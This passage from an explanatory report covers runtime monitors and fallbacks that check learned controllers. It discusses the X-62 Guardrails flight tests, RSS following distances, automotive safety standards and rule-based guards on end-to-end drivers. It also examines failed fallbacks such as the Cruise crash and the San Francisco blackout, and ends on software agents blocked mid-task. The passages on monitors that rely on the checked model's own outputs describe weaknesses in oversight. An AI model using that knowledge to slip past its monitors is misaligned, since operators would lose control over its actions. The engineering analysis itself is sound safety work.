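When Auto GCAS intervenes, it carries out a fixed manoeuvre. Singletary and colleagues designed a gentler monitor, Guardrails, which uses control barrier functions to mix the pilot's commands with those of a fallback. In September 2024, they tested it with the US Air Force Test Pilot School on five flights from Edwards Air Force Base, using the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 modified for testing flight software. As far as Singletary and colleagues know, nobody had used control barrier functions on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft before.

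The fallback is a 180-degree turn at constant altitude. Like other implicit designs, Guardrails simulates its fallback during operation, and its margin *h* is roughly how close the simulated path comes to breaking a limit. The command that goes to the aircraft is

*u* = (1 − λ)*u*_pilot + λ*u*_fallback, where λ = e^(−β*h*) as long as *h* is zero or more.

The constant β sets how early the fallback begins to have a noticeable effect. With β = 1, the pilot's commands have a weight of 95% at a margin of 3 and 39% at a margin of 0.5. At a margin of zero only the fallback acts, and because the fallback keeps the aircraft inside the safe set, the blend does too. The blend requires only the simulated margin, while a standard barrier filter would also require calculating how that margin changes with each of the model's eight state variables, which takes a lot of computation.

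Across 14 test points, the pilots tried to break the limits. In the altitude test, Guardrails kept the aircraft between a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to push through each in turn. Because λ never reached 1, the pilot always kept some control. In another test, the pilot flew straight at a geofence, a boundary around the permitted airspace. Guardrails turned the jet parallel to it and then, for about 25 seconds, cancelled the pilot's attempts to roll towards it. The hardest tests combined the geofence with altitude and load limits, and one lasted ten minutes.

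The altitude and geofence limits held, but the aircraft slightly exceeded its load limits. The load factor is the number of g that the aircraft pulls, and the permitted range was 0.2 to 4. Guardrails enforced this range by capping the commanded value. In its model, the actual load follows the command with a simple lag and can't overshoot. The aircraft's actuators behave in a more complicated way, and the measured load went past the limits by fractions of a g, which should have been impossible under the model. Singletary and colleagues report success on all 14 test points despite these violations, and suggest capping the command at a stricter value or modelling the actuators in more detail.

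The limits can also conflict with each other. A level turn at bank angle φ requires a load factor of 1/cos φ. In one of the combined tests, Guardrails banked the jet to 75 degrees, where holding altitude takes about 3.9 g, nearly the maximum allowed.

Sharing control also made the jet bounce gently up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, as authority passed back and forth between pilot and fallback. Giving the fallback more weight near the limit would have reduced the bouncing, but Singletary and colleagues wanted the pilot to keep meaningful control there. In some tests, the jet also lost speed rapidly. Guardrails did not control airspeed and had no limit that would have prevented this, so its guarantee did not cover the loss of speed.

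### Neural networks as proposers

A human was the proposer in all of these tests, although the X-62 can fly under AI control. In one respect a hostile pilot is a fair substitute for a neural network, because the proof doesn't depend on where the commands come from. However, a network could change its commands much faster than a pilot can, and the overshoots came from fast actuator behaviour that the model had simplified. The theorem also assumes that the proposer's commands don't jump as the aircraft's state changes. A network that picks from a list of manoeuvres could break that assumption.

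AI has flown the same aircraft in more demanding conditions. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the jet used infrared sensor data to guide itself into intercept positions against a T-38 training jet. The 2024 tests can't establish how well Guardrails would restrain a proposer that flies such intercepts.

Singletary and colleagues list taxiing under neural network control among the tasks in which runtime assurance has succeeded, along with aerial refuelling and flying uncrewed aircraft along corridors. Taxiing suits the method because the aircraft moves slowly, the pavement has clear edges and the fallback can be to stop. However, the monitor needs a source for the aircraft's position that is independent of the steering network, such as satellite navigation.

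Mehmood and colleagues tested neural controllers only on simulated F-16s. No learned controller has a service record under a runtime monitor comparable to that of pilots flying with Auto GCAS.

### Standards and regulation in 2026

ASTM F3269, a standard published in 2017 and revised in 2021, sets out methods for keeping an uncrewed aircraft's flight within safe bounds when its software contains complex functions, which can include neural networks. These methods limit what the aircraft can do as a result of the functions' output. Hobbs and Li describe the two versions as the first certification recommendations for runtime assurance. They consider runtime assurance the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced controllers, until engineers can prove enough about neural networks themselves.

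Regulators have focused more on the learned component. In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025), they cover supervised and unsupervised learning, and apply to AI that assists people (Level 1) or works with them under human oversight (Level 2). Systems that operate with little or no human intervention belong to Level 3. The article does not mention reinforcement learning, the usual way to train a neural controller, and Hobbs and Li had already called for more research on how to certify it.

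Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and apply the framework to each area of aviation. A September overview of EASA's recent work (EASA, 2026) lists a new draft of its guidance from June but not the second proposal. Under one principle in the overview, an AI tool used by an aviation organisation may not need qualification if something else fully and independently verifies its output. This principle concerns tools rather than flight controls, but the reasoning is the same as in runtime assurance.

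The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prefers to work case by case, according to Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*. It has published a 31-page roadmap, described in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*. In *Technical Discipline*, the FAA accepts that traditional design assurance is not enough for machine learning. In late September 2026, its *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a final report on research that ended in 2024, describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

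A joint industry standard could give both regulators a common basis. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (2025) describes the American and European approaches as "complementary, yet presently different". SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), two bodies that write aviation standards, aimed to publish guidelines in June 2026 for developing and assuring machine-learning equipment. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists the document as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

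### Why aircraft suit the method

Runtime assurance has worked well in these cases partly because engineers have long understood the physics of flight. Singletary and colleagues modeled the jet as a single point, ignored wind and still kept it within its altitude and geofence limits. Engineers needed only a few numbers to define the safety limits: a minimum height, a maximum load and a boundary on a map. Conventional instruments can show whether the aircraft is within these limits, so the monitor needs no learned component. This advantage disappears when the instruments are wrong, as they were on the Boeing 737 MAX and on Qantas Flight 72.

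There is also nearly always a recovery manoeuvre available. There is usually empty air above a fighter, and a pull-up or level turn takes the aircraft away from the hazard. Neither keeps the aircraft safe forever, since fuel runs out, but both give the pilot time to wake up or regain control. A needless pull-up usually wastes only a few seconds of a mission. Not every emergency in the air has such a recovery, and the crew of Air France Flight 447 had no reliable automatic one.

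Auto GCAS has the further advantage that the ground doesn't move, so a stored map can describe the hazard before the flight begins. Lockheed Martin and the US government have built a companion system, Auto ACAS, which prevents mid-air collisions and also uses no machine learning. But its monitor has to track other aircraft during the flight and allow for what their pilots might do next.

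## How do self-driving cars check a learned driver?

A monitor in a car can't rule out every collision, because other people on the road may brake or swerve at any moment. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, describe a car surrounded by traffic on a busy motorway, which can't escape if a neighbouring car steers into it. The only sure way to avoid such situations is to stay off the road, so they aim for a car that never causes an accident and can cope with reasonable mistakes by others.

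Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into five common-sense rules, expressed mathematically. A driver should not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on right of way. The driver should also take care where the view is limited, and avoid any accident that can be avoided without causing another.

### The following distance

To satisfy the first rule, the car behind must leave enough room to stop if the car in front suddenly brakes. RSS considers the worst case. The front car brakes at a rate of up to *b*_front. The rear car takes a time ρ to respond, during which it may even be accelerating at up to *a*, and then brakes at a rate of at least *b*_rear. If the two speeds are *v*_rear and *v*_front, the minimum safe distance is

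*d* = *v*_rear ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*_rear + *a*ρ)²/(2*b*_rear) − *v*_front²/(2*b*_front),

or zero if this is negative.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (about 45 miles an hour). The rear car takes 1 second to respond, accelerates at 3 m/s² during that second and then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car covers 21.5 metres and reaches 23 metres per second before it starts to brake, then needs another 66.1 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres. The safe distance is therefore 21.5 + 66.1 − 25, or about 63 metres.

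This extends the earlier wall example to a moving obstacle. If the front car stands still and the response time is zero, the formula reduces to *v*²/(2*b*), the ordinary stopping distance.

The car measures its own speed, the speed of the car in front and the actual gap, which it compares with *d*. The other four inputs are assumptions. Engineers can test three of them on their own car, though its braking will still vary with the road surface. The fourth is how hard the car in front can brake, which the rear car can't determine. The table shows how changing one assumption at a time changes the answer.

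| Assumption | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| Values above | 63 m |
| Rear car responds in 0.5 seconds | 43 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² | 41 m |
| Front car brakes at 10 m/s² | 68 m |
| Front car can stop instantly | 88 m |

If the rear car allows for braking of only 8 m/s² and the front car brakes at 10 m/s², the rear car can hit it at about 6 metres per second even though it followed the rule. If the rear car assumes stronger braking, such collisions are rarer but every gap is longer. In the last row, the car treats all moving traffic as if it were parked. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the values because they determine what a driver may assume about everyone else.

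When the gap falls below *d*, the car must brake at *b*_rear or harder once the response time is over, and continue until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. An argument by induction, like the one for Simplex, shows that a car following this rule never hits the car in front, provided the assumptions hold. The car can also work out its response to each neighbour separately and obey the strictest limit on its acceleration. This avoids the conflicts that can arise between two monitors on an aircraft, but whether it does so depends on the choice of rules. If RSS also required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, that rule could contradict the one about the car in front.

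*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the distance rules for cars travelling in the same direction and in opposite directions. It treats these as separate cases because it assumes a car must stop and change gear to switch between them. This verification makes the arithmetic the most dependable part of an RSS monitor. The assumed values and the measured gap between cars are less certain, and the measurement usually comes from a learned component.

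### Sharing a safety requirement between parts

Carmakers must also show that the hardware and software running such rules are reliable enough. The main standard is ISO 26262, which deals with faults such as a broken chip or a programming error. Schildbach (2018) explains the procedure in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*. Engineers list the ways a malfunction could hurt someone and score each for exposure (how often the situation arises, from 0 to 4), severity (0 to 3) and controllability (0 to 3, where 3 means that a driver could hardly prevent the harm). A total of 10 gives the strictest Automotive Safety Integrity Level, ASIL D, while 9, 8 and 7 give C, B and A. A lower total, or a zero in any category, requires only ordinary quality management. Driverless cars tend to get high levels because there may be no one on board who can take control.

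The level determines how rigorously engineers must develop and check a part, so a high level is expensive. The standard lets them reduce that burden through ASIL decomposition, in which two redundant parts share one requirement. According to documentation from the software company No Magic, a level D requirement can be split into two level B requirements, a C and an A, or a D and a QM. The parts must be sufficiently independent, and each must meet the original requirement alone. Parts that aren't independent enough keep the original level, according to *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019). Two copies of a program rarely qualify, since Schildbach notes that even separate teams writing the same software tend to make the same mistakes.

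The split into D and QM seems to suit a learned driver because engineers could develop the network to ordinary standards while the monitor carries the whole safety requirement. But the monitor would then have to meet that requirement by itself, which includes detecting the hazard.

BMW had this problem with its first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company used separate camera, lidar and radar channels, so that an error in one would not affect the car's reaction. This should have allowed a lower safety integrity level for each channel. However, no perception system can be certain of detecting every pedestrian within 50 metres, so no channel could meet the requirement alone. All three had to keep the original level, because the standard made no allowance for redundancy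 in perception, where the car needed it most.

### Hazards without a fault

ISO 26262 assumes that the intended behaviour is safe and covers only departures from it. If nobody has specified that a car should slow down for potholes, hitting one at full speed doesn't count as a malfunction. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues complained in 2017 that a car could fully meet the standard and "still crash into everyone and everything" because of bad logic in its code.

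ISO (2022) addressed this gap with ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality*, first published in preliminary form in 2019. It covers hazards that arise while everything works as designed, for example because a system misperceives its surroundings, can't handle unusual conditions or makes a decision that people don't expect. The standard describes these causes as particularly relevant to machine learning. If a network overlooks a pedestrian in dark clothes, its code may have run as written on working hardware. Engineers are supposed to look for the conditions that trigger such errors, then improve the design or restrict where the system may operate, and keep watching for new problems after release.

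A monitor with flawless code can fail in the same way, so engineers also need evidence about its perception. Werling and colleagues say that ISO 21448 is vague about how to turn an acceptable accident rate for the whole car into targets for its parts, and they use statistics to derive those targets.

In a simplified example, a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors detect one. In 1,000 test encounters, the first sensor misses no pedestrians, the second misses one and the third misses two. Allowing for the limited data, Werling and colleagues estimate the sensors' failure rates at 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. To support the same figure by testing the complete car, engineers would need a hundred times as many encounters, or about 100,000 successful stops.

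The saving depends on the sensors failing independently. If heavy spray, for example, made two sensors fail at once in one encounter in 10,000, the failure rate would be at least 10⁻⁴, nine times the estimate. The networks for the three sensors learn from separate datasets to make simultaneous failures less likely.

### Three designs on the road

BMW's system, Personal Pilot L3, drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres an hour. A "comfort channel" does the ordinary driving using all the sensors combined. The car also checks its safety limits separately with each type of sensor, and if two or more checks find a violation, it switches to a fallback path. In the simplified version that Werling and colleagues analyse, each check compares the gap to an obstacle with a safe distance that depends on speed. The checks and the voting are simple enough that the analysis assumes they work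 exactly as specified. Neural networks still track the objects in all three channels, so this monitor combines symbolic rules with learned perception.

BMW also made the task easier by limiting where and how fast the system drives. Werling and colleagues recommend such limits when a safety target seems unachievable. In one of their examples, engineers drop automatic lane changes because the sensors would probably fail too often to meet the target.

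Waymo's driving model and the layer that checks its trajectories are less separate. In its 2025 account, Waymo says the last stage of the model generates both the trajectories and "signals for trajectory validation". The check may therefore rely partly on information from the model it is checking, and an object the model misses could be absent from both the plan and the check. In August 2026, Waymo called this AI-based layer "independent". It can be independent in the sense that it is a separate component and catches some of the model's mistakes, but neither account describes a proof that it meets a specification.

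NVIDIA's DRIVE AV software is closer to a classic proposer and monitor, at least in outline. NVIDIA describes an end-to-end network that handles the core driving and a "parallel classical safety stack" that adds redundancy and guardrails. According to NVIDIA's product page, the safety stack is certified and has its own perception and planning. This could let it detect an obstacle that the network missed. But NVIDIA's descriptions don't explain how the software resolves disagreements between the two stacks, or whether the classical stack also uses neural networks for perception.

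The first car with this software, the Mercedes-Benz CLA, is also an easier case because it uses Level 2 automation, in which a person supervises the driving at all times. Werling and colleagues explain that in a Level 2 lane-keeping system, engineers can limit how sharply the software steers without needing complex perception, and the driver can correct the milder errors that remain. At Level 3, the driver may look away and respond more slowly, so the car's own perception and control have to handle far more of the danger.

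### The case against many small modules

Early self-driving systems had one module to find pedestrians, another to track cars and another to read traffic lights. Waymo now calls this arrangement "modular spaghetti". The company says it was hard to maintain and required engineers to decide in advance which information mattered. Larger models learn this from data, and their performance can keep improving as data and computing power grow. In one of Waymo's examples, a police officer directs traffic by hand after a crash. A module that reported only "person in road" would leave out the officer's signals, which the car needs to follow.

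Tesla goes further and favours fully end-to-end driving. Its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, holds that perception, prediction and planning have no well-defined interface between them, so any boundary that engineers draw will lose something. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports that he also thinks a network can learn subtle value judgements from real driving, such as whether to go through a deep puddle or briefly enter an empty oncoming lane. Writing a rule for every such choice would be hard. The British company Wayve also trains a single model for the whole task and, according to Understanding AI, argues that such a network adapts more easily to new cities.

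Waymo also supports using large models but opposes relying on one network alone. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at the scale at which it operates. He gave no figures, and Axios pointed out that the industry standards Waymo wants would favour its own long head start.

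These arguments are strong against narrow interfaces inside the driver, where lost information makes the driving worse, but weaker against a check on the finished trajectory. The monitor needs to detect only whether another vehicle is coming and, if so, its distance and speed. It doesn't have to choose between the puddle and the oncoming lane. The check therefore needs much less information than driving does, though that information still has to be right.

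### Evidence that checking reduces harm

The companies mostly publish results for whole cars. Waymo reports less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers over more than 100 million driverless miles. This is good evidence that the complete system is safe, but it doesn't show how much the checking layer contributes. To show that, Waymo would have to report how often the layer blocks a trajectory and what would have happened otherwise. NVIDIA cites the CLA's top award from Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, but that award covers the whole car, including how well it protects people in a crash.

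Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more directly in simulation. In *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, they attached a rule-based guard to TFv6, an existing end-to-end driver, without retraining it. The guard's five rules cover obstacles on the planned path, speed limits, red lights, pedestrians and sharp steering at speed. Each rule limits acceleration or steering. Like a barrier filter, the guard then chooses the permitted command closest to the driver's original command.

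Its obstacle rule uses a variant of the RSS distance that leaves out acceleration during the response time. In the earlier example, it would require 45 metres instead of 63. The guard partly makes up for this by blocking the throttle when there is an obstacle on the path, unless the obstacle is clearly pulling away.

The test consisted of 100 pairs of short routes with rare hazards. Both routes in a pair presented the same hazard, one with familiar objects and layouts and the other with unfamiliar ones. The benchmark's protocol called for three runs of every route.

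| Share of routes | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Successful, familiar scenes | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| Successful, unfamiliar scenes | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Pedestrian collisions | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Collisions with fixed objects | 15.0% | 7.7% |
| Collisions with vehicles | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Driving too slowly | 72.3% | 92.0% |

The guard thus helped most where the driver was least prepared. Assuming the collision figures come from 300 runs, pedestrian collisions fell from 19 to 9 and collisions with fixed objects from 45 to 23. Collisions with vehicles fell only from 14 to 10, which could easily be chance. The results without the guard come from the benchmark's public leaderboard, while Patiño Idarraga and colleagues ran the guarded version themselves. Both versions used the same network weights, but some of the difference could still come from the separate runs.

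The guard made the car slower, and the share of routes that timed out rose by 5 to 8 percentage points. The benchmark's main driving score hardly changed on the unfamiliar routes, rising from 79.5 to 80.0, because it penalises both collisions and stalled journeys. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues object that the score should never penalise a cautious stop like a crash. They have a point, but a car that drives too slowly on 92% of routes would fail to meet one of RSS's original aims, which was to avoid driving so defensively that the car blocks traffic. On a second benchmark, with scenarios the driver already handled well, the guard lowered the success rate from 99.0% to 94.8%.

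The guard is also less independent of the learned driver it checks than a Simplex monitor would be. It gets its object detections and its map of the scene from the driver's own network, and it uses the driver's planned path to decide which obstacles matter. If that path swerves around an obstacle, the guard narrows the area it watches to avoid blocking the manoeuvre, so a badly planned swerve could relax the check at the wrong moment. Radar provides some protection because it can detect a solid object that the network doesn't recognise. In one test, the driver accelerated towards a wall painted to look like open road, and the guard intervened.

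Engineers can also build safety constraints into the driver itself. *DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026) uses constraints during training and safety guidance while the planner generates its path. It had 48% fewer catastrophic failures than a leading planner on a standard benchmark. This is evidence that explicit safety requirements help, but *DriveSafer* doesn't provide a separate monitor, so confidence in the result still depends on the planner.

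A separate guard has the opposite limitation, since it can reject a bad plan but can't come up with a better one. In another test by Patiño Idarraga and colleagues, the driver planned a path into the oncoming lane. The guard couldn't accept any command that followed the path, so it stopped the car and the route timed out. In simulation, stopping only lowers the score, but on a real road a stopped car can become an obstacle, as Waymo's robotaxis did during a blackout in San Francisco.

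## What if there is no safe fallback?

The proof behind runtime assurance assumes that the fallback works from every state in the safe set. In practice, engineers also need to know the fallback coverage, which is the share of situations in which the fallback leads to an acceptable outcome when the monitor triggers it. If the monitor triggers the fallback 1,000 times and 990 of those episodes end acceptably, the coverage is 99%.

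Inside a correctly calculated safe set, coverage is 100% by definition if "acceptable" means staying within the stated limits. Real coverage is lower, partly because models are imperfect and partly because the limits leave out things people care about. For example, a car that stops across a fire station's exit avoids a collision but blocks the fire engines. Coverage also counts all failures equally, so with 99% coverage, the remaining 1% could be delays or deaths.

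### States with no way out

Sometimes recovery is impossible. In the wall example, a vehicle at −8 with a speed of 5 will hit the wall whatever it does. A monitor prevents this by keeping the vehicle in its safe set, as long as the world behaves as the model predicts. But a pedestrian might step out from behind a van, five metres in front of a car moving at 10 m/s. Even if the car immediately brakes at 8 m/s², it needs 6.25 metres to stop. If it can't swerve either, the monitor has no good option, even though the proposer made no error.

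In other states, a recovery manoeuvre exists but would be dangerous. The requirements for Auto GCAS, the F-16's ground-collision system, rule out an automatic pull-up when the aircraft is flying too slowly or its nose is too high relative to the airflow. They also rule it out during landing and aerial refuelling, and when a supporting subsystem has failed. These exclusions are sensible, but the monitor never calls the fallback in those conditions, so they don't lower the coverage figure. A designer could even raise coverage by switching the fallback off in every difficult case, which is why the figure means little without a list of the exclusions.

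Hobbs and colleagues advise against runtime assurance for systems that a simple controller could run and for systems that aren't critical to safety or the mission. Their reasons don't include the lack of a safe fallback, which seems more basic, because a monitor with no safe action to choose can only raise an alarm.

### A pull-over that dragged a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The safety engineer Philip Koopman (2024) reconstructs what happened next in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, using reports that Cruise commissioned. The robotaxi struck the pedestrian at 18.6 miles an hour, ran over her and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. A twentieth of a second later, it set off again to pull over. It dragged the pedestrian, trapped underneath, about 20 feet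 at up to 7.7 miles an hour. It might have continued for up to 100 feet, but it stopped because a wheel spun against her body and the car detected a problem with its motion.

The pull-over was a fallback meant to reach a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman points out that, despite the name, the risk doesn't have to be minimal.

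According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software could respond to a collision by pulling the car over or keeping it where it was, depending on features such as the place and severity of the impact. Pulling over often makes sense because a car that stays in a traffic lane may cause another crash. In this case, the software classified the collision as a side impact and pulled the car over when it should have kept it still. Both fallbacks were reasonable in some situations, so the design's coverage depended on choosing correctly between them.

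The commissioned investigation found no hardware or software failure. The crash resembles the hazards ISO 21448 covers, which arise without a fault. Cruise updated the software so that the car would have stayed stopped in this incident. It estimated that without the update, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Over 200 million miles, that would mean 2 to 20 such collisions. Ordinary road testing could easily miss a problem this rare, so the fallback's measured coverage might look nearly perfect.

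Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already moving. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed their permission to move after it had probably hit a pedestrian and lost track of her.

### The San Francisco blackout

A car that waits for permission depends on someone being free to give it. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But a car sometimes asks remote staff to confirm that it may proceed, and waits until they reply.

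In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) describes how this went wrong. The cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 PM, confirmation requests rose far above their usual volume, replies slowed, and some cars stood at intersections while they waited. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 PM. Between noon and 11 PM, its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. Only 829 cars operated there during those hours, so some must have stopped more than once, though KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo says ordinary congestion and other drivers caused some of the stops.

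More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, so coverage for these stops was above 96% if an acceptable outcome means that the car eventually gets going. If the car must get going within two minutes, coverage was zero, because the regulator counts only stops longer than that.

SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported in its summary of a city hearing that at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. One emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline, KQED reported.

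Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That seems right if the fallback includes only the car's software, which stopped and asked for help as intended. But the company's design relied on help arriving, so the remote staff were part of the fallback too. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith has argued for years that the definition of a minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard (*On Waymo's Traffic Jams*). He thinks a car that just pauses in an active lane in a way a human driver wouldn't arguably belongs in a lower category of automation.

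### When everyone needs the same helper

A shared fallback can work almost all year and then fail for a whole fleet. Suppose a fleet of cars shares ten remote operators, who can each answer one request a minute. On a normal day the fleet sends 4 requests a minute, so nearly every car gets an immediate answer. During a blackout it sends 14 a minute, but the operators can answer only 10, so the queue grows by 4 cars every minute.

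| Time since the blackout began | Cars waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 20 | 2 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 120 | 12 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 240 | 24 minutes |

If an acceptable outcome means that help starts within two minutes, coverage falls from nearly 100% to zero after five minutes, even though no car or operator has malfunctioned. If the lights come back after an hour and requests return to normal, the queue shrinks by only 6 cars a minute and takes another 40 minutes to clear. About 900 requests wait too long in total, but the fleet sends about 2.1 million a year, so its annual coverage is still about 99.96%.

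In the example, nearly all the failures happen within about an hour and a half, in the same city, when ambulances also need the roads. An engineer who assumed that requests fail independently, at a rate of about 1 in 2,300, would wrongly conclude that even two particular cars would almost never get stuck at the same time.

The real situation can be worse, because a stuck car may block others that then ask for help. In images of the blackout, Smith noticed robotaxis blocking one another and suggested that clearing them might require moving particular cars first. That is difficult if the system handles each car independently. Requests for help might also not get through. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) quotes experts who suspected that the blackout had interrupted mobile phone service, though Waymo later attributed the delays to the number of requests.

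More staff would help. At the hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles nationwide. But staffing for the worst hour of the year is expensive, and Waymo has also tried to reduce demand. It can now tell the fleet about a regional outage so that cars at dark traffic lights "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", a company manager said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This suits blackouts, since the cars had already crossed thousands of dark intersections without trouble. It would help less after an earthquake, when the cars might face collapsed roads and confused traffic at once. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator,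 call for extra permits for fleets above a certain size, so that companies must show they can handle failures on this scale.

### Handing control to a startled crew

A fallback that relies on people can fail even when they are immediately available. In June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 over the Atlantic. As designed, the flight control system rejected the inconsistent readings, disconnected the autopilot and automatic throttle, and switched to a mode with less protection. The captain was resting, so two copilots were left in control.

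The pilot at the controls raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, French investigators attributed his excessive inputs to "the startle effect and the emotional shock at the autopilot disconnection". Within a minute, the aircraft was outside the conditions in which it could fly safely. It stalled (its wings no longer produced enough lift), and the pilots never recovered. The crash killed all 228 people aboard.

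The crew could have recovered by using the standard procedure for unreliable airspeed, which was to hold a suitable pitch and engine thrust, but neither copilot called for it. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, neither had trained to fly the jet by hand at high altitude or with questionable airspeed readings. Aviation authorities and the manufacturer had considered the risk manageable because they expected crews to diagnose the problem quickly and apply the procedure.

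The stall warning made the task harder. It sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped while the aircraft was still deep in the stall, because it relied on a sensor reading that the system discarded whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response, the readings became valid and the warning started again.

A human fallback covers only the cases where the person has enough time, information and practice. Automation tends to reduce practice, since a crew with a reliable autopilot rarely has to fly without it. It also tends to leave people the hardest cases, because those are the ones it can't handle.

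### Safe commands that ruin the mission

A vehicle can also avoid every collision and still become unable to finish its task. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) studied this on a simulated highway. A car had to pass certain checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and reach its goal within a fuel budget. They inserted faults into the planner's commands that could make the car skip a checkpoint or waste too much fuel while still driving safely.

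The study compared several monitors on 108 runs each. An ordinary Simplex monitor checked only driving safety. Others also checked whether the mission was still possible, either in the current state or several steps ahead.

| Monitor | Missions completed | Detection of impossible missions | Entered a restricted area |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Simplex, driving safety only | 44% | 0% | 31% |
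| Mission check, current state | 44% | 41% | 29% |
| Mission check, looking ahead | 73% | 59% | 15% |

Checking only the current state detected many problems but didn't raise the completion rate, because the monitor often intervened too late. Checking one or two steps ahead brought completion to only 52% to 54%, while checking four steps ahead brought it to 72%. A state that is safe now can therefore still lead to a failed mission, just as it can lead to a collision. However, in runs without faults, the four-step monitor rejected 8% of commands that would have been fine.

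The study also gives a rough idea of fallback coverage. The fallback kept the car in its lane and slowed it down, which can't recover a missed checkpoint or fuel already burned. Tsai and Hariri analysed 30 runs in which the look-ahead monitor failed, and the fallback had started in all of them. Even if it also started in every successful run, its coverage was at most about 72%. In 24 of the 30 failures, the car breached the driving-safety limits, so most of them involved more than a missed goal. Better detection alone would not have been enough in many of these runs.

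The faults were artificial, and a rule-based planner issued the commands in the main test. In a smaller test of 36 runs per method, a neural network issued the commands. It completed 28% of missions alone, 25% with a monitor for driving safety and 75% with the mission check. These figures have wide margins of error, but they are consistent with the results of the main test.

### What is a safe state for a software agent?

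A software agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out tasks by running commands, editing files and calling other programs. It can't physically collide with anything and is easy to pause, but an unfinished task can do damage because other people and programs keep working while the agent is paused.

Suppose an agent is migrating an online shop's records to a new database layout. It makes a backup at 2:00 and begins to copy a million records. By 2:30 it has copied 600,000, and the monitor blocks its next command, which would delete part of the old data. The shop has been taking 20 orders a minute, with some saved in the old layout and some in the new one.

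If the agent stops, it can do no further harm, and nobody loses data immediately. But a program that reads only one layout will miss some orders, so the shop may charge customers twice or fail to ship their orders. Stopping is a good fallback only if everything else can work correctly with the data as the agent left it.

Restoring the 2:00 backup would undo the migration and make the database consistent again, but the shop would lose 600 orders. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) reproduced this problem on a small scale in *Can You Undo It?* Deleting a database table that an agent had created made the database look exactly as it had before the agent acted, but it also erased a row that someone had added later. With text files, they tried merging the changes instead of restoring the old copy. Merging preserved later work when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but overlapping edits needed a separate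 decision.

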